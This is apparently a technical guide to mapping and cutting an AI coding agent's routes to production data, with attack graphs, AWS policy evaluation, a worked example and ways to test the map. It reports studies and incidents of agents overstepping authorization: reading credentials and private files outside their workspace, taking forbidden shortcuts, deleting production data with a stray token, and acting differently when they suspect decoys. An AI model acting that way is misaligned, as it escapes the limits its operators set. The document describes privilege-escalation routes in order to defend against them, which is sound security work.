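Even when every question about a system is decidable, listing each route separately is rarely sensible. Twenty consecutive steps with two alternatives each produce more than a million routes from only 40 links. A useful list contains the links and everything the agent can reach through them.

A list of routes can be complete only relative to a stated model, which must specify the identities, credentials and resources, the rules by which access changes, and the programs whose behaviour the reviewer relies on. Within that model, a finding that no route exists can be as certain as a mathematical proof, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

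Covert channels, which carry signals through side effects, are usually outside the model. For example, one program can slow down a shared processor in a pattern that another program can measure. Miller and Shapiro deliberately ignore these channels. Covert channels are probably a smaller concern for changes to production than for stolen secrets, because another program would have to detect the signal and act on it to change anything.

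Software flaws are outside it too. The PostgreSQL tool that AWS corrected in September was supposed to be read-only, and a reviewer who recorded it as read-only would have ruled out a route that existed.

In several of the accidents, people would have left something out of the model or described it wrongly. PocketOS's token was in a file unrelated to the task, the Kiro engineer's role was broader than expected, and Grigorev's old state file replaced the current one partway through the work. Even a perfect algorithm would have given the wrong answer each time if it had relied on what those people believed. A claim that no route leads from an agent to the bookings database therefore needs a date and a record of what the reviewer searched, since a developer may save a new token the next morning.

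## How is a map of an agent's effective access built?

An access map is a directed graph of identities, credentials, processes and data. An arrow from one item to another means whoever controls the first can control or influence the second, so any path of arrows from the agent to production data is a route. Security teams have long used similar graphs, called attack graphs, to trace how an intruder could move through a network. These graphs also suit agents because the arrows show what an agent could do, whether by mistake or because someone misled it.

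A team can build the map in five steps:

1. Name the production data and what would count as harm to it.
2. Work backwards from the data to every identity and process that can write, delete or restore it.
3. Work forwards from the agent to everything it can read, write, run and reach over the network.
4. Join the two searches wherever they contain the same item.
5. Repeat from each newly found item until a full pass adds nothing.

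The first step needs to list each kind of harm separately, because different identities can cause different harms. For the bookings database, harm could mean deleting the bookings, changing their prices, taking the service offline for an hour, or losing the means to restore it. A login that can only add rows can't delete the database but can fill it with false bookings. Backups and encryption keys need their own entries.

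The team works backwards from the data, listing the logins that can write to it, the management identities that can delete it, and anyone who can delete a backup, shorten its retention period or disable its key. For each identity listed, the team asks who can act as it, who can change its rights, and who can write anything it reads. The map should also include people with production logins.

The team works forwards from the account and machine the agent actually uses. It records the files the agent can open or edit, the programs it can start, the identities those programs run under, and the services it can reach.

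The map requires both searches. At PocketOS, a backward search would have shown that any account token could delete the production volume, but not that the agent could open a file containing one. A forward search could have found that file, but among a great many harmless ones. Together, the searches could have identified the token as the link between the agent and the production volume.

### What the arrows mean

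*Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) explains how to design a graph for BloodHound, a widely used mapping tool that began as a way to trace attacks through Windows networks. Arrows should point in the direction of access. If a user belongs to a group that controls a system, an arrow runs from the user to the group and another from the group to the system. No arrow runs back to the user, because the group gains no control over its members. Similarly, when an agent can edit a nightly job's script, the arrows run from the agent to the script, then to the job, then to the database.

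Robbins advises modelling the outcome of an access decision and leaving out the mechanism behind it. BloodHound draws one arrow from a computer to each user logged on to it, because someone with full control of the computer can impersonate those users. A map for an agent can likewise have one arrow from a laptop to each identity whose saved login the agent could use.

Merging items can hide routes, though. If one node stands for "the laptop with the token", the map can't show that the same token is also on a build server. Each item needs a unique identifier, and Robbins rules out usernames, email addresses and hostnames. A storage volume's ID is safer than the label "staging volume", which records only what someone believed about the volume.

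*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs. One shows how authority passes from one identity to another, and the other shows where content comes from and where it can flow. A tool appears in both, because the agent needs authority to call it and then reads what it returns. A team that prefers a single map can label each arrow "authority" or "information", because revoking a credential removes only the authority arrows.

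### Steps that need several conditions at once

Some steps work only when several conditions are met at once. SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* gives an example from Jamf, a system for managing computers. A person who can edit scripts in Jamf can't run anything until a policy also tells the computers to run the script. An arrow straight from "can edit scripts" to "controls the computers" would be wrong, but leaving that permission off the map would hide part of a real route.

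BloodHound, made by SpecterOps, solves this with two kinds of arrow. According to SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, its path search ignores arrows that don't give control by themselves. BloodHound separately looks for sets of these arrows that together give control, and for each set it adds a new arrow that the search can follow. Users can open the new arrow to see the conditions behind it. Defenders need that detail because removing any one condition breaks the step.

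Other tools express the same idea as a logical rule:

P₀ ← P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so P₀ becomes true once every condition from P₁ to Pₙ is true. For the AWS route in which someone starts a machine with a stronger role than their own, the rule is roughly:

agent can act as role R ← agent may pass R ∧ agent may launch a machine and choose what it runs ∧ R trusts the virtual machine service

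The last condition is easy to forget. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* points out that a role works with a service only if the role's trust policy names that service. Without a suitable role, an agent cannot use the other two rights to gain access this way.

MulVAL, an open-source tool popular with researchers, builds attack graphs from facts and rules. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that the facts describe the state of a system and the rules describe an attacker's possible moves. MulVAL's output shows which facts and rules lead to a given compromise.

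### Why the repetition ends, and what it costs

Let A₀ be the set of statements that are true of the agent at the start, such as "can read the laptop". Each pass applies every rule to the statements found so far:

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ {P₀ : some rule P₀ ← P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ has all of P₁, …, Pₙ in Aₖ}

The process ends when a pass adds no new statements. This must happen eventually because passes never remove statements and only a limited number are possible. With N possible statements, at most N passes can add something. If every machine or account an agent could create had its own entry, the list could be endless, which is the source of the undecidability result. The map keeps the list finite by using a single entry for each kind, such as "any machine the agent can start with role R".

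*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, an early paper on attack graphs, calls the underlying assumption monotonicity. It means that no step undoes a condition that another step needs, so an attacker never has to backtrack. The assumption reduces the computation required from exponential to polynomial. For example, if an agent could have or lack each of 40 kinds of access, an exhaustive analysis would have to examine 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Repeated passes would finish after at most 41, because every pass before the last adds at least one kind of access and the last confirms that there is nothing left to add.

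Ou, Boyer and McQueen, in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, criticized earlier research for not accounting for how the running time grows. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) explains that it stays manageable in MulVAL because the number of facts, and therefore the running time, is polynomial in the size of the network. A polynomial running time can still be long. For example, a general rule that mentions three items has up to a billion possible combinations in a company with 1,000 items, although most never match.

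Parisel calculates that finding every agent's possible influence on every other takes up to n(n − 1)m² comparisons, where n is the number of agents in a company and m is the number of actions each can take. With 200 agents and 50 actions each, that is about 100 million comparisons. A computer can do these quickly, but people would need far longer to collect accurate facts about the 200 agents.

Agents can lose access, for example when a token expires or when an agent deletes a staging database that another route would have needed. The map keeps the lost access anyway as a precaution, so it may show a route whose steps can't all happen.

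Denials are harder to handle because, under a rule such as "allowed unless a policy forbids it", adding a policy takes access away. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that logical attack graphs can't trace causes properly when their rules contain negation, though one extension of MulVAL addresses this. It is simpler to work out the provider's decision first and enter only the result as a fact. If the agent could remove the denial, the map needs another rule for the access the agent would then gain.

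### How a provider combines its policies

Working out that decision takes care, because several policies can apply to one request. In AWS, an identity policy belongs to a user or role, and a resource policy belongs to the thing they want to reach. Either can allow access. Other policies act as ceilings, which grant nothing themselves but limit what the rest can grant:

- A service control policy limits the identities in an organisation's accounts.
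- A resource control policy limits access to the organisation's resources.
- A permissions boundary limits one user or role.
- A session policy limits one temporary login.

AWS (2025) sets out how these combine in a draft guide for its European cloud. Requests fail by default, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every grant. For most resources within one account, the logic comes to:

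allowed = no explicit denial ∧ both organisation ceilings allow it ∧ (direct grant ∨ (grant ∧ boundary allows it ∧ session policy allows it))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and an unset ceiling counts as allowing the request. A grant can come from the identity policy or from a resource policy that names the role. A direct grant is a resource policy that names a user or a temporary session itself, and the boundary and session policy can limit it only through an explicit denial. Encryption keys and role trust policies have stricter rules, and requests between accounts follow a different procedure.

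Suppose an agent's role has an identity policy that lets it delete any file in the company's storage, and a permissions boundary that includes only reading. The table shows how what the agent can do changes as people add policies.

| Policy added | Can the agent delete a file? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | The boundary doesn't include deletion |
| A storage policy that lets the role delete files | No | The boundary still limits the role |
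| A storage policy that lets the agent's current session delete files | Yes | The direct grant bypasses the boundary |
| The same session grant, plus an organisation policy that denies deletion | No | An explicit denial overrides every grant |

A reviewer who checked only the identity policy would misjudge the first, second and fourth cases, and one who checked only the boundary would misjudge the third.

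### What existing tools compute

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can do this calculation for chosen resources using automated reasoning. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that a component called Zelkova translates policies into logical statements and gives them to solvers, programs that determine whether any values could make a set of statements true. This lets the analyser cover all the requests a policy could allow, while a tester could try only some of them.

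The analyser originally looked for access from outside a company. In June 2025, AWS (2025) added a feature that finds the users and roles inside an organisation that can reach selected resources, which is closer to what a map needs. AWS lists storage buckets, DynamoDB tables and snapshots from its database service RDS among the resource types the feature covers, but not running RDS databases. The feature also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS charges for each resource monitored, according to its *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, so companies have a reason to leave resources out.

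AWS describes each of these findings as concerning a user or role whose own policies combine to give it access. An agent may also gain access through a second role. NCC Group's free tool *Principal Mapper* (PMapper) looks for these indirect routes by representing an AWS account's users and roles as a directed graph and simulating AWS's access decisions. A search for who can read a file also returns anyone who can't read it directly but could launch a machine that can.

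PMapper and similar tools find only the kinds of steps that someone has programmed into them. In September 2021, Bishop Fox, a security company, tested four tools against 31 known ways of gaining extra rights in AWS. PMapper detected the most, 22. None of the four fully handled policy conditions, such as limiting a rule to requests from certain network addresses. Datadog's *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* presents a newer catalogue of 65 ways and reports that 27 of them (42 per cent) were not detected by any open-source tool the company evaluated. A clean result from one of these tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent's role can't gain more rights.

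BloodHound can follow routes from one platform to another. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reported in July that the paid edition had added AWS and Microsoft's identities for AI agents. That edition already covered GitHub and the login service Okta, among others. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) describes a client where any employee with an account provisioned through Okta could take over critical code repositories and the powerful AWS roles that pipelines used. A review of Okta, GitHub or AWS alone could easily have missed such a route. SpecterOps sells the product and doesn't name the client.

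Robbins explains that BloodHound's Windows model deliberately ignores firewall rules and entries that deny access. In the hundreds of networks the team had seen, internal firewalls rarely blocked a route and denials were extremely uncommon. These omissions can add false routes to the map but can't hide real ones. A company that relies heavily on denials and permission ceilings in its cloud accounts would get many more false routes if its map ignored them.

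Credentials missing from the map are a more serious gap, because they do hide real routes. BloodHound records which repositories a GitHub token covers, as SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess* describes, but it doesn't record who has saved a copy of the token in a text file. MulVAL can represent such a file if someone adds it. Researchers have extended MulVAL to software supply chains and, in *ATAG* (2025), to applications built with AI agents. But a rule about nightly jobs can't reveal any routes until someone enters the company's own jobs as facts.

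| Tool | What it computes | What the team still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| IAM Access Analyzer | Which users and roles can reach selected AWS resources under all the policies together | Chains through a second role, running RDS databases, secrets in files, what pipelines load, services outside AWS |
| PMapper | Chains among the users and roles of AWS accounts | Kinds of step it doesn't recognise, policy conditions, secrets in files, what pipelines load, services outside AWS |
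| BloodHound | Paths within and between the platforms it supports | Unsupported services such as Railway, secrets in files, the company's own jobs that copy data |
| MulVAL | Everything that follows from the facts and rules it receives | Any fact or rule that nobody has entered |

### A worked example

Suppose the car rental company keeps its live bookings database and its backups with a hosting company. The rental company's coding agent has no production login, but it can write to the code repository and a staging database, read a developer's laptop, and send requests over the internet.

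Working backwards from the live database, the team finds three things that can change it. The live service can write to it, and a reviewed pipeline controls which code the service runs. A nightly sync job copies corrected vehicle details and prices into it from the staging database. The hosting company's management interface can delete the whole database and is the only thing that can delete the backups.

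Working forwards, the team searches the laptop and finds a token for the hosting account. The table shows what each pass adds.

| Pass | What the agent can now do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Write to the repository and the staging database, read the laptop, send requests over the internet | People gave it this access |
| 1 | Propose code to the pipeline | The pipeline takes its code from the repository |
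| 1 | Supply rows to the sync job | The job reads the staging database |
| 1 | Use the hosting token | The token is in a file the agent can read |
| 2 | Change the code of the live service | A reviewer approves the change |
| 2 | Change vehicle details and prices in production | The job copies the rows without checking them |
| 2 | Call the management interface | The token is valid and the agent can reach the interface |
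| 3 | Change bookings through the live service | The service's login can write to them |
| 3 | Delete the live database and its backups | The token's scope covers both |
| 4 | Nothing new | |

The map contains three routes:

- Pipeline route: agent → repository → reviewed pipeline → production
- Laptop route: agent → laptop → token → management interface → production and backups
- Sync route: agent → staging database → nightly sync job → production

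### How many cuts the company needs

A cut removes one arrow from the map. No two of the three routes to production share an arrow, so blocking all of them takes at least three cuts. The company could do it with exactly three by removing the agent's write access to the repository, revoking the token and stopping the sync job.

Few companies would want that, since the agent's code has to reach customers somehow. To leave only the reviewed pipeline, a company would have to cut both the laptop route and the sync route. Cutting the laptop route alone would protect the backups, because no other route reaches them.

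In a graph of simple arrows, the smallest number of cuts that separates two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no arrow (Menger's theorem). A team can use this to prove that fewer cuts wouldn't be enough. Steps with several conditions can make the smallest set of cuts much harder to find, because a cut can remove any one of the conditions. For example, either blocking the agent's connection to the management interface or revoking the token would close the laptop route.

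What a company protects depends on where it cuts a route. Revoking the token protects both the backups and the live database, while removing only the interface's right to delete backups leaves the database exposed. SpecterOps calls an arrow like the token's, which many routes have to use, a choke point. Deleting the file that contains the token is less effective than revoking the token, because another copy may exist in an old download or a log.

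The count of routes is accurate only if the map is complete. If the management interface also displayed the live database's password, another pass would add a fourth route, from the token to the password to the database. Revoking the token would close this route, provided the agent hadn't already copied the password, but removing the interface's permission to delete things would not. And if the laptop contained a reviewer's repository login, the agent might be able to approve its own code, bypassing the review that was the company's reason for leaving the pipeline open.

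Backups can also stop being useful even if they are protected from deletion. If the sync job copies wrong prices into production and nobody notices, each new backup will contain them too, and once the retention period has passed, no correct copy will remain.

### Ranking the routes

A real map may contain far more routes than a team can deal with at once. The team can rank them by how much damage each route could do, whether the company could reverse the damage, and how many independent gates the route has. A gate is a check, by software or a person, that a change must pass before it takes effect.

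| Rank | Route | Worst damage | Could the company reverse it? | Independent gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laptop | Loss of all bookings and backups | No, unless the hosting company has its own copy | 0 |
| 2 | Sync | Wrong vehicle details and prices throughout the database | Yes, from backups, if someone notices in time | 0 |
| 3 | Pipeline | Changes to any record that the live service can write | Yes, from backups, but newer bookings would be lost | 1, the reviewer |

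The laptop route ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other two is a judgement. Bad code in the live service could do more damage than the sync job, and the pipeline route ranks third only because a reviewer has to approve the code. A company whose reviewers approve most changes without reading them should rank the pipeline second.

To judge reversibility, the team can ask who would restore the data, from which copy, how long it would take and what would be missing afterwards. A waiting period before deletion belongs in the reversibility column rather than among the gates, because it doesn't block the request and only gives the company time to cancel it.

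A gate is independent only if the agent can't operate it, change its settings or shape the evidence behind its decision. Automated tests aren't an independent gate if the agent can edit them. Parisel uses the term "decision manipulation" for cases where an agent can influence another agent that approves its requests. Two human reviewers who both rely on the agent's summary of a change are likely to miss the same mistake, so they provide less protection than two independent gates.

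When ranking routes, it is safer to begin with those that have no gates and whose damage the company can't reverse, then argue about the rest case by case. Scoring each property from one to five and multiplying the results is less reliable. The scores only show order, so a route that scores four doesn't do twice the damage of one that scores two, and multiplying can rank a catastrophic route below several moderate ones. The number of steps in a route is a poor guide to its danger too, since the PocketOS deletion took several. The table leaves out likelihood because nobody has reliable rates for it.

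An inventory has one row for each route the team has chosen to track. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, a named owner and a stated purpose, and the row can start with these. The template below lists the row's fields vertically to fit the page, with the laptop route filled in.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, owner and purpose | Coding agent; head of engineering; maintains the pricing code |
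| Data and harm | Live bookings and backups; deletion |
| Starting access | Reads files under the developer's account; sends requests over the internet |
| Steps and their conditions | Finds the token in a settings file; calls the management interface, if the token is valid and the network allows it; deletes the database and backups |
| Identity that makes the change | The developer's hosting account |
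| Kind of arrows | Authority |
| Evidence and date | File search and the host's token settings, 5 October 2026 |
| Assumptions | The host deletes at once and asks for no confirmation |
| Independent gates | None |
| Damage and reversibility | Loss of all bookings; the company has no other copy |
| Best cut and its side effect | Revoke the token; the developer's deployment script stops working |
| Decision, person responsible and deadline | Revoke and replace with a staging-only token; platform team lead; 9 October 2026 |

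## How can the map be tested and kept up to date?

An access map records what a team knew on a particular day, and some of that knowledge comes from documentation and colleagues' memories. The team can compare the map with how the systems behave in four ways: reconciling it with logs, attempting writes that should fail, planting decoy credentials, and running the agent in a replica. These checks can reveal missing routes but can't prove that the map is complete.

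### Reconciling the map with write logs

Databases and cloud services can record each write along with the identity that made it. To test the map, the team takes a few months of these records, groups the writes by identity, interface, source machine and type of operation, and looks for the route on the map that accounts for each group. A busy database may log millions of writes, but they usually fall into a small number of groups. If a group matches no route, the map is missing one.

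Suppose the car rental company finds that a login called "reports" changes a few hundred prices on the first of each month. Nobody had put it on the map because reporting logins normally only read data. The login belongs to a script that copies exchange-rate corrections from a shared spreadsheet. The team adds the script to the map, then checks whether the coding agent can edit the spreadsheet.

Logs show only the routes that people and programs have used. Before the PocketOS deletion, a check against the logs would probably have found nothing wrong, because there is no sign that anyone had ever used the token to delete a volume. Three months of logs may also miss a job that runs once a year.

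A write can match a listed route and still have an unexpected origin. AWS warns that when agents reuse people's credentials, nobody can tell the agents' actions from the people's in the audit logs. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, adds that when hostile text redirects an agent, account-level security checks may detect only valid credentials and permitted commands. The rental company's sync job would pass reconciliation even if it copied wrong prices one night, because the log would show the usual login writing the usual rows.

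Tracing such writes also requires logs of the agent's activity. *Reduce AI Agent Over-Privilege* (2026), by Obsidian Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, recommends recording who invoked the agent, which identity and tool it used, what it accessed and what happened. The team should keep these logs where the agent can't edit them.

### Attempting writes that should fail

In a refusal test, the tester attempts a harmless write that, according to the map, the agent can't make. The tester uses the agent's machine, account and network connection, because a test from an administrator's laptop wouldn't show what the agent can do. Each test also needs a control, which is the same request from an identity that should succeed. Without one, a mistyped address or a server that is down can look like a refusal.

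Suppose the rental company has revoked the hosting token on the developer's laptop and replaced it with one for staging only. It might run these tests:

| What the map shows | Attempt from the agent's environment | Expected result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staging login can't write to production | Change the colour of a marked test car in the live database | Refusal | The live service's login makes the same change |
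| The new token covers only staging | Delete an empty, disposable volume in production | Refusal | An administrator deletes the volume |
| The agent can't approve its own code | Approve a harmless pull request | Refusal | A reviewer approves it |

In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small laboratory study, the test service refused requests without a credential and requests with a faked identity. As a control, a legitimate client also sent 100 requests, and all of them were completed.

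Tests that attempt destructive actions should use disposable items or a copy, in case the actions succeed. But a copy may have different access rules from the original, so a refusal there proves little about the original unless the team has checked that the rules match.

A refusal shows only that one identity could not make one request at one time. The tester therefore has to repeat the attempts with every credential the agent could obtain, and the test still misses any credential nobody has found. Routes through other processes need a different test, because the agent's own write is supposed to succeed. For the sync route, the tester changes a marked car record in staging, waits for the nightly job, and looks for the change in production.

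AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* includes testing identity controls through simulated attacks only at the highest of its five maturity levels. A company can run a handful of refusal tests before reaching that level, because they take much less preparation.

### Planting decoys and scanning for real credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that has no legitimate use and raises an alarm when someone tries it. If the alarm shows that the attempt came from the coding agent's machine, the agent could also have reached a real credential stored in the same place.

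A decoy's location makes a large difference. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, a language model had to export protected records from a test service. The service had decoys, including a fake key in a backup file, but it also exposed a real key on a debugging page. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, read the real key and exported the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model. In 20 sessions the real key was still exposed, and the model exported the records every time. In another 20 the debugging page was gone, and in the last 20 it contained a decoy. The model exported nothing in either of these groups, but it tried the decoy in 19 of the last 20 sessions and lost its access. Removing the real key therefore accounted for all the measurable prevention, while the decoy added detection. Both models were far smaller than commercial ones, and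 the instructions in the 60 sessions told the model where to look, so these rates may not apply to other agents. Still, an unused decoy is weak evidence that an agent never looks for credentials, because the agent may have found a real one first.

A legitimate agent can set off the alarm too. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, one had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page anyway, used the decoy and was locked out. Smith (2026) says in *New Features*, a post for the decoy company Tracebit, that coding agents on engineers' laptops read everything they can reach, including decoys. Tracebit's product has a feature that teaches approved agents to avoid decoys, which reduces false alarms. A team testing its map should leave that feature off, because those alarms are useful findings.

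Smith also reports that in 951 simulated attacks, 95.9 per cent of the agents that gained administrator access triggered a decoy before their first critical action. Those agents had been set to attack, and an agent fixing a rounding error would probably explore less. Decoys have to resemble real credentials. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), skilled attackers can recognise decoys made from a template because they lack details specific to the organisation.

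Decoys often can't stop the damage either. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a personal blog post, notes that alarms from a common type of AWS decoy key take minutes to arrive, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Ghifiardi's purpose-built system blocked a client within about a third of a second in each of two trials, too few to show its usual speed. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results from trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, along with a warning that decoys could create a false sense of security.

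Scanners, which search files for text that looks like a credential, can find real secrets before an agent does, but they miss many. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), the most precise of nine tools found 6 per cent of the secrets. Scanners have changed since, but *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) still found large gaps. Gitleaks missed a credential followed by any of eight characters, out of 16 that are common in source code. TruffleHog found every AWS key that appeared with its companion secret but none that appeared alone.

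A team can measure how well its scanner works by hiding a few harmless test secrets in typical places and counting how many the scanner finds. The team should also ask each provider for a list of active tokens and trace where each one is stored. This check could have drawn attention to PocketOS's account token without anyone having to find the file.

### Watching what the agent reaches for

A replica copies the agent's working environment, including its tools, files and types of credential, but contains invented data and has no connection to real services. The team runs the agent there on ordinary tasks and on some it can't finish as instructed, such as one that supplies the wrong staging password. The team records every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every credential it tries.

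The tests include blocked tasks because agents tend to seek more access when something fails. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many models choose more powerful tools than a task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that they do so more often after a tool fails.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind, with 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The test environment left both the permitted and the forbidden path open, and a simulated user answered questions but never volunteered a warning. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6 per cent with planted instructions, so a team that tests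 only hostile input would miss much of the problem.

In one task, an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target that was somewhere in its workspace. It listed the machine's environment variables, searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps. A team that checked only the final answer would have recorded a failed task and missed how the agent reached that file.

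Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions they had specified in advance, so agents may also have overstepped in other ways. A single run per task can also miss a problem. When they ran 30 of the tasks three times each, 24.3 per cent of agent-task combinations included at least one overstep.

A low rate of overstepping may mean only that the agent is bad at its job. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) placed tempting shortcuts in 648 test cases. Llama 4 Maverick took a shortcut in about 3 per cent of runs, but completed only 27 per cent of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took one in 57 per cent of runs and completed 92 per cent of its tasks. Cao and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Most of the shortcuts taken involved reading too much data, which may expose a credential but doesn't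 by itself change production.

An agent that suspects a trap may also act differently. In Smith's trials, telling agents there might be decoys cut the rate of full compromise from 20 to 3 per cent, so the instructions in a replica shouldn't mention the test. Finally, a replica contains only what the team knew to copy, so if PocketOS had built one without the forgotten token, the agent might have passed every test.

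### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent never oversteps in n independent runs. If its true chance of overstepping in each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

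After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate of overstepping is about 1 per cent, so an agent that does 200 tasks a day could still overstep about twice a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of the same task usually aren't. If the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the task, 300 runs of ten tasks would provide only ten independent observations, and the bound would be about 26 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues compared tasks with and without direct harm, the difference looked highly significant if every run counted separately (p = 0.002) but not if each pair of tasks counted once (p = 0.12).

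*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that when a study reports no adverse effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the team's recording catches only half of all oversteps, the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent even after 300 runs with none recorded. This limit also applies only to tasks like those tested, with the same model and setup. The team has to restart the count for each new model version, but the map stays the same because it never relied on the model's behaviour.

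### Who reviews the map, and when

Each route needs one owner with the power to cut it, who may not be the agent's owner. For the sync route, it would be whoever runs the nightly job. Obsidian Security suggests that security engineers run the overall programme, the people in charge of each platform make the changes, and business managers accept any remaining risk in writing.

Guidance from 2026, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, names five anti-patterns:

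- reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident
- reviewing every agent equally often, whatever its risk
- reviewing by hand, without tools
- treating IAM Access Analyzer's findings as information instead of work to do
- discovering permission changes at the next review because no alert went out

AWS recommends scanning every agent's role daily, dealing with findings weekly, and holding formal reviews more often for agents that can write to production data. It recommends automated reviews because hundreds of roles are too many to check by hand, and human reviews because software can't judge whether a recent change was expected. AWS sets no interval for the formal reviews, but a company might start with monthly reviews for routes that have no gate and could cause irreversible damage, and review the others every three to six months.

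The guidance covers roles in AWS, and most of the tools it recommends are AWS's own. A company could follow all of it and still miss another provider's token in a text file. Obsidian Security argues that quarterly reviews are too slow for agents and that only continuous review will do. It sells continuous monitoring, but it's right that some changes can't wait for a scheduled date. At least five kinds should trigger a review at once:

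| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A connector gains an operation that writes | Which identity the tool uses and what that identity can change |
| Token | A developer creates a token or widens its scope | Where copies are stored and which refusal tests now fail |
| Role | Someone adds a permission to the agent's role | Whether the role can now reach production or act as another identity |
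| Workflow | A deployment job loads a new script | Who can edit the script and anything else the job reads |
| Shared resource | Staging starts using the production message queue | What staging can now change or exhaust in production |

Companies can automate some of these triggers. AWS, for example, can send an alert almost immediately when someone changes a role. No alert goes out when a developer pastes a token into a file, so the team also needs regular scans.

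### Should permissions follow observed use?

Obsidian Security recommends basing an agent's permissions on what it does. The team records the agent's tool calls for 14 to 30 days and works out the smallest set of permissions that covers them. It then tests the new policy in a mode that logs violations without blocking them. Finally, it enforces the policy, with a way to roll it back if something breaks. AWS also recommends using activity logs to find unused permissions, because people otherwise have to guess what an agent needs.

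When people guess which permissions are needed, they seem to grant too many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. With so much excess, even a crude method could remove a lot of unnecessary access.

One objection is that the method removes permissions an agent needs only rarely. If a task comes up once every 90 days, a 30-day recording misses it two times out of three. Sonrai Security's *How AI Agents Accumulate Permissions Over Time and the Associated Security Risks* proposes removing unused permissions anyway and granting them temporarily on request, with approval "in seconds". That suits a quarterly report better than an outage at 3 a.m., when nobody may be awake to approve the request. An approval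 given in seconds may also involve little thought. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging such systems by the legitimate requests they refuse and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

The method removes unused permissions from the agent's own role, so critics are only partly right when they also object that dangerous but unused access goes unexamined. But a report on those permissions would not have listed PocketOS's token, which was not the agent's own. The method will also keep an agent's power to approve other people's access if the agent uses it regularly, and Parisel warns that ordinary reviews can miss this kind of power.

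A more basic problem is that agents use access they don't need. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of 544 scenarios. Permissions inferred from such behaviour would include that unneeded access. Obsidian Security advises widening an agent's access when new observed behaviour requires it, which carries the same risk. AWS warns against widening permissions after an access-denied error without first asking whether the agent should have attempted the action.

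*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing permissions from the text of each task when someone assigns it. This avoids relying on past behaviour. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than anyone intended.

Records of which permissions an agent uses are most useful for finding ones to consider removing. A company can remove most unused permissions by default and restore one if something breaks. But usage alone shouldn't determine whether an agent keeps permission to delete data, alter backups or change access. A person should name the task that requires the permission, and if nobody can, the company should remove it even if the agent uses it every week. If the task is real but rare, such as restoring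 a database, the company can give the permission to a separate identity that the agent can't use, and staff can test it in restore drills.

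## How can unwanted routes be removed or narrowed?

A team removes a route by cutting one of the connections shown as arrows on the access map, so that no request from the agent can reach production that way. It narrows a route by keeping the connection but limiting what the agent can do through it. The measures below run roughly from those that close the most routes to those that protect a single interface. In each, something other than the model blocks the request, so the measure works whatever the model writes.

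### Separating production from everything else

A company gets the most protection by giving production its own cloud account, logins and network. An identity in the staging account then has no rights in production unless someone grants them there. If an agent working in staging empties a storage folder or makes itself an administrator, it does so only in staging. Separation therefore closes most routes that depend on shared resources or on the right to change access rights.

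The separation has to cover the management interface as well as the data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a single Railway token could reach both staging and production. A private network for the database would not have helped, since the agent reached the management interface over the internet. Backups and encryption keys are safest in a third account, so that an agent that gets into production can't also destroy what the company needs to recover.

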